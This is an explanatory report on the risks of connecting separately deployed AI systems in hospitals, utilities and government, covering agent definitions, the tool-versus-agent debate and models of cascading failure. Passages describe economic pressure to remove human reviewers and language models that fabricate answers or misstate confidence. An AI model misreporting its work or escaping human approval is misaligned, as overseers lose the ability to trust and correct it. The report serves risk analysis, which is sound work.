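# Connecting separately deployed AI systems in hospitals, utilities and government: the risks, and why operators keep them apart

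## AI systems in hospitals, utilities and government, and what connecting them means

Hospitals, utilities and government departments all run AI systems. Each organisation has usually bought or built its own, tested it alone and approved it for its own purposes. Connecting two such systems means letting the output of one affect the other through any channel, such as software, a shared file or an electricity cable. The operators, which are the organisations that run the systems and answer for them, usually decide whether to connect them. An operator that has tested a system only by itself knows little about how it will behave when it receives input from another system.

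### What the systems take in and put out

Most of the AI systems described below are narrow tools, which do one set task, such as forecasting load or flagging a scan, and do not choose their own next steps.

One hospital AI system whose workings are public forecasts demand for beds. In *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* (2022), King, Farrington and colleagues describe a tool they built for the bed planners of a London teaching hospital. Four times a day, the software pulls the live records of everyone in the emergency department. For each patient, it picks one of twelve models according to how long the patient has been there, and that model estimates the probability of admission from things like age, triage score and the number of specialist consultations. The software then combines the probabilities, allows for how long admission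 usually takes, and adds an estimate for people who have yet to arrive. The planners get an email with the likely number of admissions over the next four and eight hours. For the eight hours after 16:00, the forecast was off by 4.0 admissions on average, against 6.5 for a conventional six-week rolling average. On data from the Covid-19 pandemic, the advantage shrank (4.2 against 4.9).

The National Health Service in England uses an AI tool that forecasts emergency admissions three weeks ahead and splits them by age, so that staff can plan children's beds separately, according to NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions*. Its inputs include past admissions, the day of the week and temperature forecasts from the Met Office, the national weather service. The UK government press release *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles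 A&E bottlenecks* reported in December 2025 that 50 NHS organisations were using the tool, all through one shared data platform.

An estimated 81% of US hospitals used some AI in 2025, based on a survey of 2,203 hospitals (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The most common use, at 73%, was software that drafts the clinical note from a recording of a consultation. Predicting which inpatients are likely to get worse came next, at 70%.

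Electricity companies also use AI mostly to forecast. ISO-NE, which runs the New England grid, ranks load forecasting as the most successful application of AI in grid operations. AEMO, the Australian market operator, reported that most of the six grid operators that met in September 2024 were exploring machine learning for similar forecasts. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two of the Texas grid operator's tools. One predicts how much charge the state's grid batteries will hold, and the other predicts the consumption of large customers whose demand can change quickly. Both forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead.

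A forecast can also lead to a decision to switch people off. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, cuts power on purpose when dry wind makes it likely that a line will start a wildfire. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 15, 2026* (2026) sets out how its machine-learning models contribute. For each location and hour, one model estimates the chance that the weather will cause an outage, and a second estimates the chance that such an outage will start a fire:

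P(ignition) = P(outage) × P(ignition given an outage)

PG&E combines the product with the probability that a fire there would turn catastrophic. A stretch of line becomes a candidate for a shutoff if the result passes a threshold or if simulated fires spread fast enough. A meteorologist then briefs a company officer, who decides whether to shut off the power. On July 15, 2026, PG&E cut power to 5,186 customers in eight counties this way.

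In government the inputs are more often text. GOV.UK Chat takes a question from a member of the public, finds relevant pages on the British government's website and writes an answer from them. Another British project, the Education Content Store, pools curriculum guidance, lesson plans and anonymised pupil assessments, which AI companies use to train tools that produce lesson plans and workbooks for schools.

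### One city, three tools

In a hypothetical city, three operators each use an AI tool. The hospital's tool forecasts bed demand from live emergency records. The electricity utility's tool forecasts load and, when demand looks likely to exceed supply, proposes which districts to cut power to. An engineer in the control room approves or rejects the proposal. The welfare department's tool flags claims for a caseworker to check.

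The hospital tool is similar to the London one. The utility tool goes beyond current practice in Texas, where ERCOT lists AI advice on load shedding (cutting power to some customers to keep the rest of the grid running) only as a possible future use. PG&E's shutoffs are the nearest real case, though they are driven by wildfire risk rather than a power shortage. The welfare tool is invented, and its inclusion here implies nothing about its accuracy or fairness.

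At the start, nobody has connected the three on purpose.

### Five kinds of connection

The mildest connection is a one-way data feed. Suppose the utility sends the hospital its list of proposed power cuts every hour. The hospital's tool uses the list as another input, on the assumption that people who rely on medical equipment at home will come in when their power fails. The Met Office temperatures in the NHS tool are a real example.

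Direct access to a utility's forecasts could give a hospital more time to prepare for a power cut. In July 2026 the weather shifted so late that PG&E missed the window for giving its public safety partners 48 to 72 hours' notice, and a hospital with access to the forecasts might see such a risk building. But it would also see forecasts of many cuts that never happen. About a third of the 7,790 customers PG&E warned that month kept their power. A feed can also leave out information the hospital or utility needs to judge a forecast. The London tool computes a full probability distribution, and if a feed passed on only the expected number of admissions, the receiving system could not tell how certain the forecast was.

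A software call makes the receiving system act. When the hospital's forecast rises above, say, 95% of its beds, its tool calls the utility's software, which removes the hospital's district from the list of power cuts and moves another district up. Unless the operators add a human check, the bed forecast changes who loses power before anyone has looked at it. The real systems described above do include a person. The London forecast is emailed to planners, and the results of PG&E's models go into a briefing for an officer.

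Messages between agents require a system at each end that can plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat, with limited human intervention. The city's three tools cannot do this, but suppose the utility and the welfare department each replaced its tool with an AI agent. The utility's agent, looking for districts to cut off, could send a message asking which streets have many residents on home oxygen. The welfare department's agent might reply with a list, or ask how long the cut would last. Engineers fix in advance what a software call can pass and what happens as a result, but they fix neither for messages between agents. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), an Australian government summary of research on the subject, gives a more everyday example, in which a business's agent places a purchase order with a supplier's agent.

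The last two kinds exist in the city already, whatever the operators decide.

One is a shared supplier. Say the hospital and the welfare department rent computing from the same cloud company. No bed forecasts or benefit claims pass between them, so strictly speaking their two tools have no channel. The arrangement belongs on the list because a fault at the supplier can reach both at once, and because the operators may not know they share a supplier. *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes the same exposure for shared AI models, software libraries and update channels. Operators do concentrate on a few suppliers. PG&E stores and processes the data for its models on Amazon's cloud, and 53% of the American hospitals in the survey by Richwine and colleagues keep their patient records in software from one company, Epic.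 Three quarters of the hospitals that use AI get at least some of it from the company that supplies their records software.

The other is physical dependence. If the engineer approves a power cut to the hospital's district, the hospital switches to its generators and its bed forecast may be wrong within the hour, even though the two tools have never exchanged data. PG&E's shutoff in July 2026 cut power to 129 critical facilities and to 151 customers on its Medical Baseline list, who have a registered medical need for energy. Machine learning helped choose which lines to shut off, but these figures do not show that any hospital lost power or that another AI system was affected.

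### Coupling and complexity

Coupling is how strongly and how quickly a change in one part of a system forces a change in another. The sociologist Charles Perrow made it one of two dimensions for classifying systems in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book about why some technologies keep producing accidents despite precautions. In a tightly coupled system, connections are so fast or rigid that there is little time or slack to stop a fault from spreading. Loose coupling leaves room to wait, substitute or improvise.

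Perrow's other dimension is how the parts interact. In a linear system, parts affect each other in an expected order, so when one breaks the staff can see what it will do to the next. In a complex system, parts also affect each other in ways that nobody planned or that the people in charge cannot see at the time. The two dimensions are independent. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly linear, because if it fails the water arrives quickly but everyone knows where it will go. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its parts interact in unexpected ways but there is usually time to sort out the problems. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, as a nuclear plant is, several small failures can combine in a way that nobody foresaw and faster than anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow called the result a normal accident, meaning that such a system will produce one sooner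 or later however careful its staff are.

Perrow charted power grids as tightly coupled and fairly linear, and welfare agencies as loosely coupled and complex. Connecting the two could create a system that is both tightly coupled and complex. This extends his argument to a case he did not discuss, and he placed systems on the chart by judgement, without measuring them.

The five kinds of connection differ in how tight they are and how easy they are to understand. A forecast emailed four times a day is a very loose connection. The automatic call that takes a district off the cut list is tight, since it can act before anyone reads the forecast, but it is simple enough that an engineer could diagram all of it. Agents exchanging messages might leave plenty of time for a person to step in and still be very hard to follow. Loss of mains power has an immediate effect but is a familiar problem, and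 hospitals have generators to give them time to respond. A shared supplier is probably the most awkward connection, because it goes unnoticed until an update reaches every customer at once.

Each of these may be manageable alone, but complexity tends to grow with the number of connections. For example, the hospital's forecast may change the list of cuts, which then changes the forecast. Perrow's scheme is a guide to where trouble could start, but it is not evidence that connected AI systems have failed this way, and such evidence is thin. Thapa and colleagues judged only 23 of the 226 sources in their review relevant to the spread of failures from one system to another, compared with 157 for new means of attack and defence.

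### How common deliberate connections are

The most direct recent account of current practice is *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an August 2026 report to the Australian government's AI Safety Institute by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. A multi-agent system has two or more agents, at least one of which can affect what another does or knows. The report found that in mid-2026 "multi‑agent coordination by design is rare". Organisations often had several agents but were not building them into systems, and the researchers had not yet seen an organisation deliberately link agents across business functions through explicit protocols.

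Some AI agents do interact with each other. Coding products start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Some customer-service systems have a router agent that hands a query to a specialist agent, usually once and with the full context attached, so often only one agent is active at a time. Office agents working for different people in the same organisation can also interact through a shared document, calendar or codebase, even if nobody set up a link between them.

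This finding may not apply well to hospitals and utilities, because it rests on consultations with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that sell agents. The acknowledgements list ten people who helped on industry practice. The finding also concerns agents built on large language models, so it would not cover a data feed between two forecasting tools or a cloud company that serves both.

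In a survey by Richwine and colleagues, 66% of American hospitals had AI integrated with their electronic patient records in 2025. The survey did not measure whether one AI tool uses what another has written, but in some hospitals this very likely happens. Nearly three quarters have software that drafts the clinical note, and 45% have software that suggests billing codes from the chart, where the notes are stored. A hospital with both may well have connected two AI systems, possibly from different suppliers, through a shared file without anyone discussing whether to connect them.

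## Where a narrow tool ends and an interacting agent begins

A hospital may well connect the software that drafts clinical notes to the software that suggests billing codes from them, but few people would call either one an agent. Governments have started to publish guidance specifically on agents, so hospitals and utilities have to work out which of their systems it covers without a settled definition of "agent".

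### Three definitions

Reid and colleagues define an agent by its loop of planning, acting and observing, with a large language model doing the planning. Software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text. A program that has a language model summarise each referral letter and then files the summary would not be an agent under this definition, because nothing about the outcome goes back to the model.

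Checking for a loop is more useful for excluding systems than for identifying agents. Reid and colleagues point out that chess engines, self-driving cars and rule-based automation also have loops, and set these aside only because language models are so much more general. They treat autonomy as a separate matter of degree, so an agent whose harness stops for approval at every other step has little autonomy but is still an agent.

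The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) use a narrower definition of an agent. Their joint guidance of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, starts with an AI model that interprets the state of the world, makes decisions and acts. Compared with an ordinary language model, an agentic system can also accomplish underspecified objectives, act autonomously, pursue goals and make long-term plans. The agencies give "minimise downtime for this server" as an example of a goal. Success is easy to measure, but the instruction doesn't specify how to achieve it. The agencies also expect agents to run without continuous human intervention, so it is doubtful whether a system that waits for approval at every step qualifies.

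*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Berlin institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, defines agents much more broadly. It counts any active software component that fulfils a function as an agent, including the controller of a heating system. It calls such a controller deterministic, and it calls an agent probabilistic if nobody can predict the outcome of its actions in advance. A few pages later, it describes a multi-agent system as a group of "intelligent agents", which perceive their surroundings, act autonomously for a time to achieve goals, and can recognise when to hand control back to a person. Most heating controllers would not meet this second definition. The study does not fully reconcile the two, although it sets out to cover interactions that involve deterministic agents.

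The disagreement comes partly from the different risks each group considers. Darius and his co-authors study harm that arises from interactions, which can involve very simple components. The Five Eyes agencies worry about what an attacker could do with an agent's permissions, so they have less reason to consider a simple device such as a thermostat.

### Four borderline cases

Four hypothetical systems show how far apart the definitions are.

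A sepsis alarm recalculates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, whenever new measurements arrive. The alarm alerts a nurse if the risk passes a threshold.

An automatic load-shedding relay cuts off a block of electricity customers when the grid's frequency falls below a set value, a sign that demand exceeds supply. If the frequency keeps falling, the relay cuts off a second block.

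A bed-scheduling optimiser assigns patients to beds so that waits stay short. It writes the assignments directly into the hospital's records and recalculates them when a discharge runs late.

In the final example, a language model has access to hospital software. When a nurse asks it to arrange a patient's discharge, it looks up the record, chooses which systems to use, reads their responses and continues until the job is done.

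None of the three publications discusses these systems, so the placements below are inferences from their wording.

| System | Reid and colleagues | Australian Signals Directorate | Darius and colleagues, broad sense | Darius and colleagues, "intelligent agent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alarm | No, because a nurse does the acting | No | Yes | No |
| Load-shedding relay | Has a loop, but no language model | No, because it has no AI model and no open objective | Yes | Probably not, because it cannot recognise when to hand over |
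| Bed-scheduling optimiser | Has a loop, but no language model | Doubtful, because it plans towards a fully specified objective | Yes | Doubtful |
| Language model with hospital software | Yes | Yes, unless a person approves every step | Yes | Yes, if it can recognise when to hand over |

The relay shows that a device can be entirely autonomous and have almost nothing to choose. Nobody approves what it does, yet it is probably the system on the list that least resembles what people now mean by an agent. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that some grid functions, such as balancing load within milliseconds or stopping an electrical failure from spreading, should run without a human in the loop because people are too slow. They add that such systems need predefined safety limits and a fallback. They base their argument on standards and earlier research rather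 than an experiment, but it fits the relay well.

The bed optimiser and the language model can both change category without anyone replacing the software. If a bed manager has to approve the optimiser's schedule, the optimiser no longer runs in a closed loop, although its calculation is the same. If engineers restrict the language model to fetching one record and answering one question, it becomes a fixed workflow. Operators therefore learn little from a supplier's use of the word "agent" and have to check how their own copy is set up.

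### A loop inside one system and a loop between two

Discussions of agents often conflate whether a system acts in a loop of its own with whether connecting it to another system creates a loop between them. The second kind of loop can form even when neither system is an agent.

Suppose the hospital and the utility in the hypothetical city set up both the hourly feed of proposed power cuts and the automatic call that removes the hospital's district from the list when the bed forecast passes 95%. The exemption lasts only while the forecast stays above that level.

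One evening the hospital's district is on the list. Many residents there rely on medical equipment at home, so the tool predicts extra arrivals and forecasts 96%. It makes the call, and the utility's software swaps the district for one with fewer such residents. At the next update the hospital's tool reads the new list, predicts fewer arrivals and forecasts 93%. The exemption lapses, the hospital's district goes back on the list, and an hour later the forecast is 96% again. The engineer in the control room sees a proposal that changes every hour for no obvious reason.

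Both tools have worked correctly, and neither has planned anything. The hospital's tool arguably now has a loop of its own, since the effect of its call comes back to it in the list, much as in a heating controller. But an engineer designed and tested the controller's loop, and can find it in one manual. In the city, the hospital and the utility may each have a drawing of only one of the links, and neither supplier would have found the problem by testing its tool alone. Whether a loop like this settles down, swings back and forth or grows out of control depends on how strongly each side reacts and how long the delays are.

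A loop can also run through people. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, gives the example of the navigation apps Google Maps and Waze. They seem only to suggest routes, but so many drivers follow the suggestions that the traffic changes, and the apps then have to predict traffic they helped create. Gwern notes that people in Los Angeles and elsewhere regularly accuse such apps of making congestion worse. The sepsis alarm creates a smaller loop when a nurse responds to the alert, the patient gets antibiotics, and the next risk score reflects the treatment.

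An agent can also run in a loop of its own without being in a loop with anyone else's system. A research agent that reads published pages and writes a memo for one member of staff is probably an example, at least until someone else's software starts to act on the memo.

The hospital's and utility's forecasting tools fall outside Reid and colleagues' scheme because neither is an agent, but under Darius and colleagues' broad definition they are interacting agents. An operator that adopted a narrow definition and reviewed only the connections between agents would miss the list that changes every hour.

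### What agents add

When two narrow tools form a loop, an engineer who has the drawings for both can at least trace it. Loops between agents are harder to trace because agents can choose their tools and whom to deal with, and can write messages in their own words.

Engineers set an outer limit on what an agent can reach, which Reid and colleagues call its action space. It includes the agent's tools, its permissions and the systems it can talk to. Within that limit, the agent can take different steps from one run to the next. A utility's agent looking for districts to cut off might consult a register of home-oxygen users one evening and skip it the next. Agents also choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, according to the Australian Signals Directorate.

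Because the agent can choose which other agents to contact, the list of connected parties is no longer fixed. It could query the welfare department's agent about vulnerable residents, or query the hospital's agent instead. Some agentic systems also start sub-agents for parts of a task, and these would not appear on any diagram drawn beforehand. A loop between the hospital and the utility might then exist one evening and not the next, which makes it hard to test for.

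A system that receives free-form messages also has to interpret them. If the hospital's agent writes "we are nearly full, please avoid our area tonight if you can", the utility's agent might treat that as information, a request or an instruction. Engineers cannot test every sentence the hospital's agent might send, as they could if a software call passed only a percentage.

### Whether tools stay tools

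An operator could try to avoid these complications by buying only tools. Researchers worried about much more powerful AI debated the same idea over a decade ago.

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made the best-known case for tools. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why it did not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of superintelligent AI. He thought the institute had neglected tools as a safer design. In his account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a set of data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a user, while the agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it scores the possible routes and displays the best one, but does not drive the car. Karnofsky believed that programmers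 could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, and that people should by default picture even an AI as capable as a human as a tool.

The bed-scheduling optimiser fits this almost perfectly. A is an assignment of patients to beds, P is a measure of waiting time, and D is the hospital's records. The two versions differ in whether the software prints A or puts it into effect.

Karnofsky also addressed the objection that a tool might need to collect data, which is already a kind of action. He replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more, and that people could let it skip particular steps of human review once experience had shown that those steps worked. This is a sensible answer, but it also describes how a tool could gradually become an agent, with each change looking reasonable at the time. Another objection was that people would build agents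 anyway in a race for power. Karnofsky thought anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore safety theory, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

Gwern replied that tools would lose out to agents, first of all for economic reasons. As software improves, the person who checks it takes up a growing share of the time. If human review accounts for a share h of the time per decision, then even infinitely fast software can speed up the whole process only by this much:

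maximum speed-up = 1 / h

If review takes half of a process's time, better software can never make the process more than twice as fast. If review takes 90%, the limit is a gain of about 11%, and the obvious way to go faster is to remove the reviewer. The reviewer may also become less useful. Gwern gives the example of chess played with computer assistance. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders, but from around 2007 the humans' own mistakes increasingly decided games.

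Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run or how long to compute should do better than one that has to take what it is given. An agent can also choose only to report, so in principle it can match any tool. Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

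Events have borne him out most clearly in programming. Agents now write software in production, and Reid and colleagues attribute much of their improvement to reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for actions whose results a computer can check. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the advocacy site If Anyone Builds It, also claims that AI companies are making their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. The site has a position to promote, but the companies' products support this claim.

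But programming is unusual because mistakes in code tend to show up quickly and automatically. Agents do worse in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to check the work. Reid and colleagues found that companies which put agents in front of customers often restricted them tightly. Typical agents turned submitted documents into structured data, or answered queries from a handbook and refused if they found no relevant source. Most of the agent startups the researchers knew of also sold narrow products. The freest agents were consumer ones such as OpenClaw, whose users do not need permission from a compliance department. So far, Gwern's concession about regulation and fear of disasters describes cautious organisations at least as well as his main argument does.

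His economic argument also applies unevenly to hospitals and utilities. A bed can take hours to become free, so it matters little if a planner spends a few minutes reading a forecast. A collapse in grid frequency has to be stopped much faster, but a simple relay can do that without a person. The need for speed is therefore a reason to remove people, but not necessarily to replace them with an agent.

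Karnofsky's forecast that AI would work as a tool by default looks poor in programming, but his separation between proposing an action and carrying it out survives in the approval checkpoint, where a person must approve an agent's proposed action before it goes ahead. That person may have less reliable information than he assumed. He imagined a clear display of options, scores and likely consequences, but language models can fabricate answers and often misstate how confident they are. A nurse who approves a model's proposed discharge plan may be relying on a fluent paragraph that isn't based on any scoring of the options.

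In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that many bounded services could together do everything people expected of one general agent. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services. LessWrong, an online forum, defines a service in this sense as one that delivers a limited result for some task with limited resources and in limited time. Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system might need knowledge of chemistry, law and history, but it would use that knowledge only to turn one text into another. Some services would coordinate others, and some would build new ones. Agents would still exist, as one kind of product among many.

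Drexler doubted that competition would force people to hand over strategic decisions to AI. He argued that systems might have to react at machine speed in a tactical emergency, but leaders with excellent AI advice could choose between good options at their own pace. In his view, giving up that choice would add risk and bring less and less benefit. His picture of AI has held up fairly well. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, credits him in the newsletter *Import AI 441* with foreseeing before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of interacting services. The London bed forecast, PG&E's wildfire models and GOV.UK Chat are all bounded services of roughly the kind he described.

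Drexler expected broad systems to consist of distinct components, each developed for its own task, but the same general-purpose language model can now power a coding assistant, a document processor and a customer-service agent. The limits of such a service come mostly from its instructions, tools and permissions, and someone can widen those limits in an afternoon.

The most useful part of Drexler's report for operators may be a short warning about his own proposal. He wrote that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents", and that services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour once they were coupled. He had no example and called for further study. The city's two forecasting tools are far from behaving like agents, but they show why a system made of bounded services is not automatically bounded itself.

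### Questions for placing a system

Since the labels are unreliable, an operator will learn more by asking what a particular installation does.

- Who carries out the output? Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish between a person who must approve each action before it happens and a person who only watches and can step in. The watcher has to notice a problem in time, so the operator should know which arrangement it has. It should also know whether reviewers ever reject anything.
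- Does the system read the result of its own action and then choose what to do next? If it does, how many rounds can it go before something stops it?
- What can it reach? The answer should cover every tool, permission and outside system, including those it has never used. Suppliers are adding agent functions to ordinary office software, so the operator has to ask again after each major update.
- Can it choose whom it deals with, or start further agents? If the answer is yes, any diagram of its connections is provisional.
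- Do its messages have fixed fields, or can it write whatever it likes?
- Does anything it affects come back to it as an input? The route may be a data feed, a member of staff who follows its advice, or a power line. This question applies to a sepsis alarm as much as to an agent, and it is the one a single operator is least able to answer alone, because half of the route may run through somebody else's organisation.

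## How a failure in one system spreads to others

The city's list of power cuts changed every hour even though both forecasting tools were working properly. If one tool breaks down, the other may fail too, and then so may anything that relies on that second tool. A cascade is a series of failures like this, in which each one leads to more. Most of the evidence on cascades comes from power grids and mathematical models, and only a small part involves AI.

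### Three routes out of one failure

The most obvious way a failure spreads is that a system loses something it needs from another. Suppose the utility's server crashes at 18:00, so the hourly list of proposed power cuts no longer reaches the hospital. The effect depends on how a programmer, possibly years earlier, chose to handle a missing list. If the hospital's tool stops forecasting, the bed planners will notice within hours and can go back to counting patients by hand. If it keeps using the 17:00 list, the planners get a forecast that looks normal but assumes a plan the utility may since have dropped.

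A failure can also push work onto another system that has no room for it. Suppose the hospital's electronic records go down and it turns ambulances away. The crews take the patients to a smaller hospital across the city, which fills past 95% that evening. If the smaller hospital has the same arrangement with the utility, the software takes its district off the list of cuts. The electricity shortage is the same size, so the remaining districts have to take larger cuts.

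A wrong output that the next system treats as correct is harder to notice than a crash. Suppose a software update makes the hospital's records count everyone in the emergency department twice, and on a quiet evening the forecast jumps to 97%. The utility's software receives only that number, so it cannot distinguish the mistake from a real surge. It exempts the hospital's district from power cuts and proposes cutting power to another district, where several people depend on home oxygen. No alarm goes off, because no system has crashed and the utility's software has responded correctly to the forecast it received.

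A missing input can become a wrong one if a tool keeps using the 17:00 list, which makes the fault less disruptive that evening but harder to find the next morning.

### A simple model of a cascade

How far a failure gets depends on how many systems it can reach and how often it brings them down. The simplest model, which mathematicians call a branching process, uses only these two quantities. Each failed system reaches n others, and each of those fails with probability q. One failure then causes, on average, this many more:

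R = n × q

Those failures cause R² more, then R³, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the series adds up to a finite total, which includes the first failure:

expected total = 1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

If each system has three onward connections and a failure has a 0.3 chance (q) of crossing each one, then each failure causes 0.9 further failures on average (R), and the expected total is 10. Adding a fourth connection to each system raises R to 1.2. Each round of failures is then larger on average than the last, and the expected total grows without limit. The fourth connection is no worse than the other three, so an operator that reviewed it by itself would find nothing unusual.

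These numbers are only illustrative, but the model is useful for comparing remedies. An operator that wants the fourth connection could keep it and add checks that lower q to 0.2. R would then fall to 0.8 and the expected total to 5, both lower than with three connections and no checks.

With three connections at 0.3, about a third of failures (0.7³, or 34%) spread to no other system, and a minority of long cascades raise the average to 10. Even with four connections, about 60% of cascades stop by themselves. An operator could therefore see several minor incidents in a row and still be running a system with R above 1.

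The model makes the strong assumptions that every failure reaches the same number of systems, that each of those systems fails independently and with the same probability, that nobody repairs or disconnects anything in the meantime, and that the supply of systems that have not yet failed is endless. The hypothetical city has only three tools, so it cannot have ten failures, and "no limit" means that a cascade could reach a large part of whatever is connected. The model also leaves out loops like the one between the hospital and the utility, in which a failure returns to a system it has already affected.

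### The Italian blackout of 2003

The assumption of a constant q is especially doubtful when failures spread by shifting load, as in the blackout in Italy on 28 September 2003. UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe, reconstructs the blackout almost second by second in its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004).

Italy was importing about a quarter of its electricity that night. At 03:01 a high-voltage line in Switzerland discharged into a tree and shut down. Its power moved to other lines and overloaded a second Swiss line, which could withstand the overload for about 15 minutes. The Swiss coordination centre had one operator on shift, who did not know about the time limit. Ten minutes after the first failure, the centre phoned Rome and asked Italy to import 300 MW less. The reduction took another ten minutes and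 was too small. At 03:25 the second line also discharged into a tree, probably because the overload had heated it and made it sag. Within about 12 seconds, the remaining lines disconnected and Italy was cut off from the European grid.

The first failure led to the second after 24 minutes, and the second brought down all the remaining lines in 12 seconds. A model with a constant q would not produce this pattern. With two lines gone, the others had to carry far more than they would have after a single failure.

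Grid operators try to prevent this with the N-1 rule. The grid must be able to lose any one component without endangering the rest, and operators must restore that safety margin as soon as possible after a loss. UCTE found that the grid complied with the rule before the first line failed. In the branching model, the rule keeps q close to zero for a first failure, but it doesn't guarantee this for a second failure that comes before operators have restored the margin.

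They had the means to restore it. Italian power stations were using about 3,500 MW to pump water uphill, which stores energy for the daytime. UCTE considered switching off the pumps the appropriate response to the loss of the first line, and the two countries' operators had done this for each other before. But they had no official procedure for it, and the Swiss asked for only 300 MW, less than a tenth of what the pumps were using.

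Once Italy was on its own, its generation fell 6,646 MW short of demand. Automatic devices disconnected the pumps and many customers, about 10,900 MW in total, which would have more than covered the gap. But as the frequency and voltage became unstable, the generators' own protective devices took about 7,500 MW of generation offline. The frequency continued to fall, and the grid collapsed two and a half minutes after the separation. In May 1993, most of Italy had lost its connections to Europe in a similar way, with a deficit of 4,100 MW, but that time the automatic disconnections stabilised the grid.

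The blackout affected more than 56 million people, according to Johnson's *Analysing the Causes of the Italian and Swiss Blackout, 28th September 2003*. It also disrupted communications. Mobile phone masts stopped working when they lost power, and people trying to reach friends and family overloaded other parts of the phone network. Parts of the internet failed when backup batteries ran out. Hospitals had backup generators. AI plays no part in either account, although Johnson suggests that the operators may have relied too much on computer-based decision support.

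### Two networks that need each other

The same blackout is the main example in a much more abstract paper, *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010), which examines how much damage two networks can survive when each needs the other. According to the paper, the shutdown of power stations caused parts of an internet communication network to fail, which then shut down more power stations.

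Their model has two networks of equal size, which can stand for power stations and the servers that control them. Within each network the links are random. Each station depends on one server, and that server depends on the same station. The cascade then runs like this:

1. Some of the stations fail at random, leaving a share p of them.
2. The servers that depend on the failed stations stop as well.
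3. Both networks now have gaps and break into pieces. Only a piece large enough to span the network keeps working, and everything in the small fragments stops.
4. Each station or server that stops in this way takes its partner in the other network with it. This creates more gaps and more fragments, and the process repeats until nothing else breaks off.

How much damage a random network can withstand depends on k, the average number of links a node has within its own network. A single network keeps a large working piece as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive the initial failure. When two networks depend on each other, that threshold rises to about 2.4554/k. With four links per node, a single network can lose almost 75% of its nodes before it falls apart, while the pair collapses when about 39% of the nodes in just one of the networks fail.

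The reason is easiest to see in the equations. If S is the share of nodes still working at the end, the equations for random networks reduce to these:

one network: S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))

two networks: S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))²

A node still works if it survived the initial failure, which has probability p, and at least one of its links leads to the large working piece of the network, which has probability 1 − e^(−kS). When two networks depend on each other, the second condition has to hold in both, so that term is squared.

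The square also makes the collapse sudden. When S is small, 1 − e^(−kS) is roughly kS, so the right-hand side of the single-network equation shrinks in proportion to S. A very small working piece can therefore still support itself, and the network shrinks gradually as p falls. In the pair, the right-hand side shrinks with S² and soon drops below S, so a small working piece cannot support itself. With four links per node, about 31% of the pair's nodes are still working just above the threshold, and practically none just below it.

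The collapse can also come late. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in a review also titled *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, reproduce simulations with 128,000 nodes close to the threshold. The working piece hardly shrinks for many rounds and then suddenly disappears. Someone watching the number of working nodes during those rounds might think the worst was over.

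Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, nodes with an exceptional number of links, stop being an advantage when two networks depend on each other. Hubs make a single network robust against random failures because most failures hit less important nodes. But in a pair of networks, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node does. For example, a large control centre might rely on one phone mast.

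UCTE's official investigation of the Italian blackout does not support the claim that communication failures caused generators to shut down. Its list of the main reasons for the shutdowns includes low frequency, turbine protection and loss of synchronism with the grid, but not loss of communication with a control centre. Telecommunications did fail hours later, which hampered engineers who were trying to restore power. From 06:31 to 13:17 the control centre in Rome received no data from the Florence area and part of the Rome area. UCTE thought this made little difference to the recovery time, although further outages around Naples and Palermo complicated the work in the south.

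The paper's map of Italy uses the real locations of power stations and servers, but the researchers assumed that each server got its power from the nearest station. The map therefore illustrates what the model would do with networks laid out like Italy's, and doesn't establish what happened in 2003 either. The mathematics is sound regardless, but the blackout is weak evidence that real networks fail this way.

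### How well the models fit real networks

When a power line fails, the electricity it carried spreads over all the other available paths according to physical laws, and can overload a line some distance away. Models that consider only which nodes are linked leave this out.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared two measures of the damage when nodes in a power grid fail. They used data on 40 areas of the grid in eastern North America and a standard test grid, and removed up to ten nodes at a time. The first measure was connectivity loss, the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. The second was the amount of demand that would go unmet, which they estimated by simulating power flows, with overloaded lines disconnecting.

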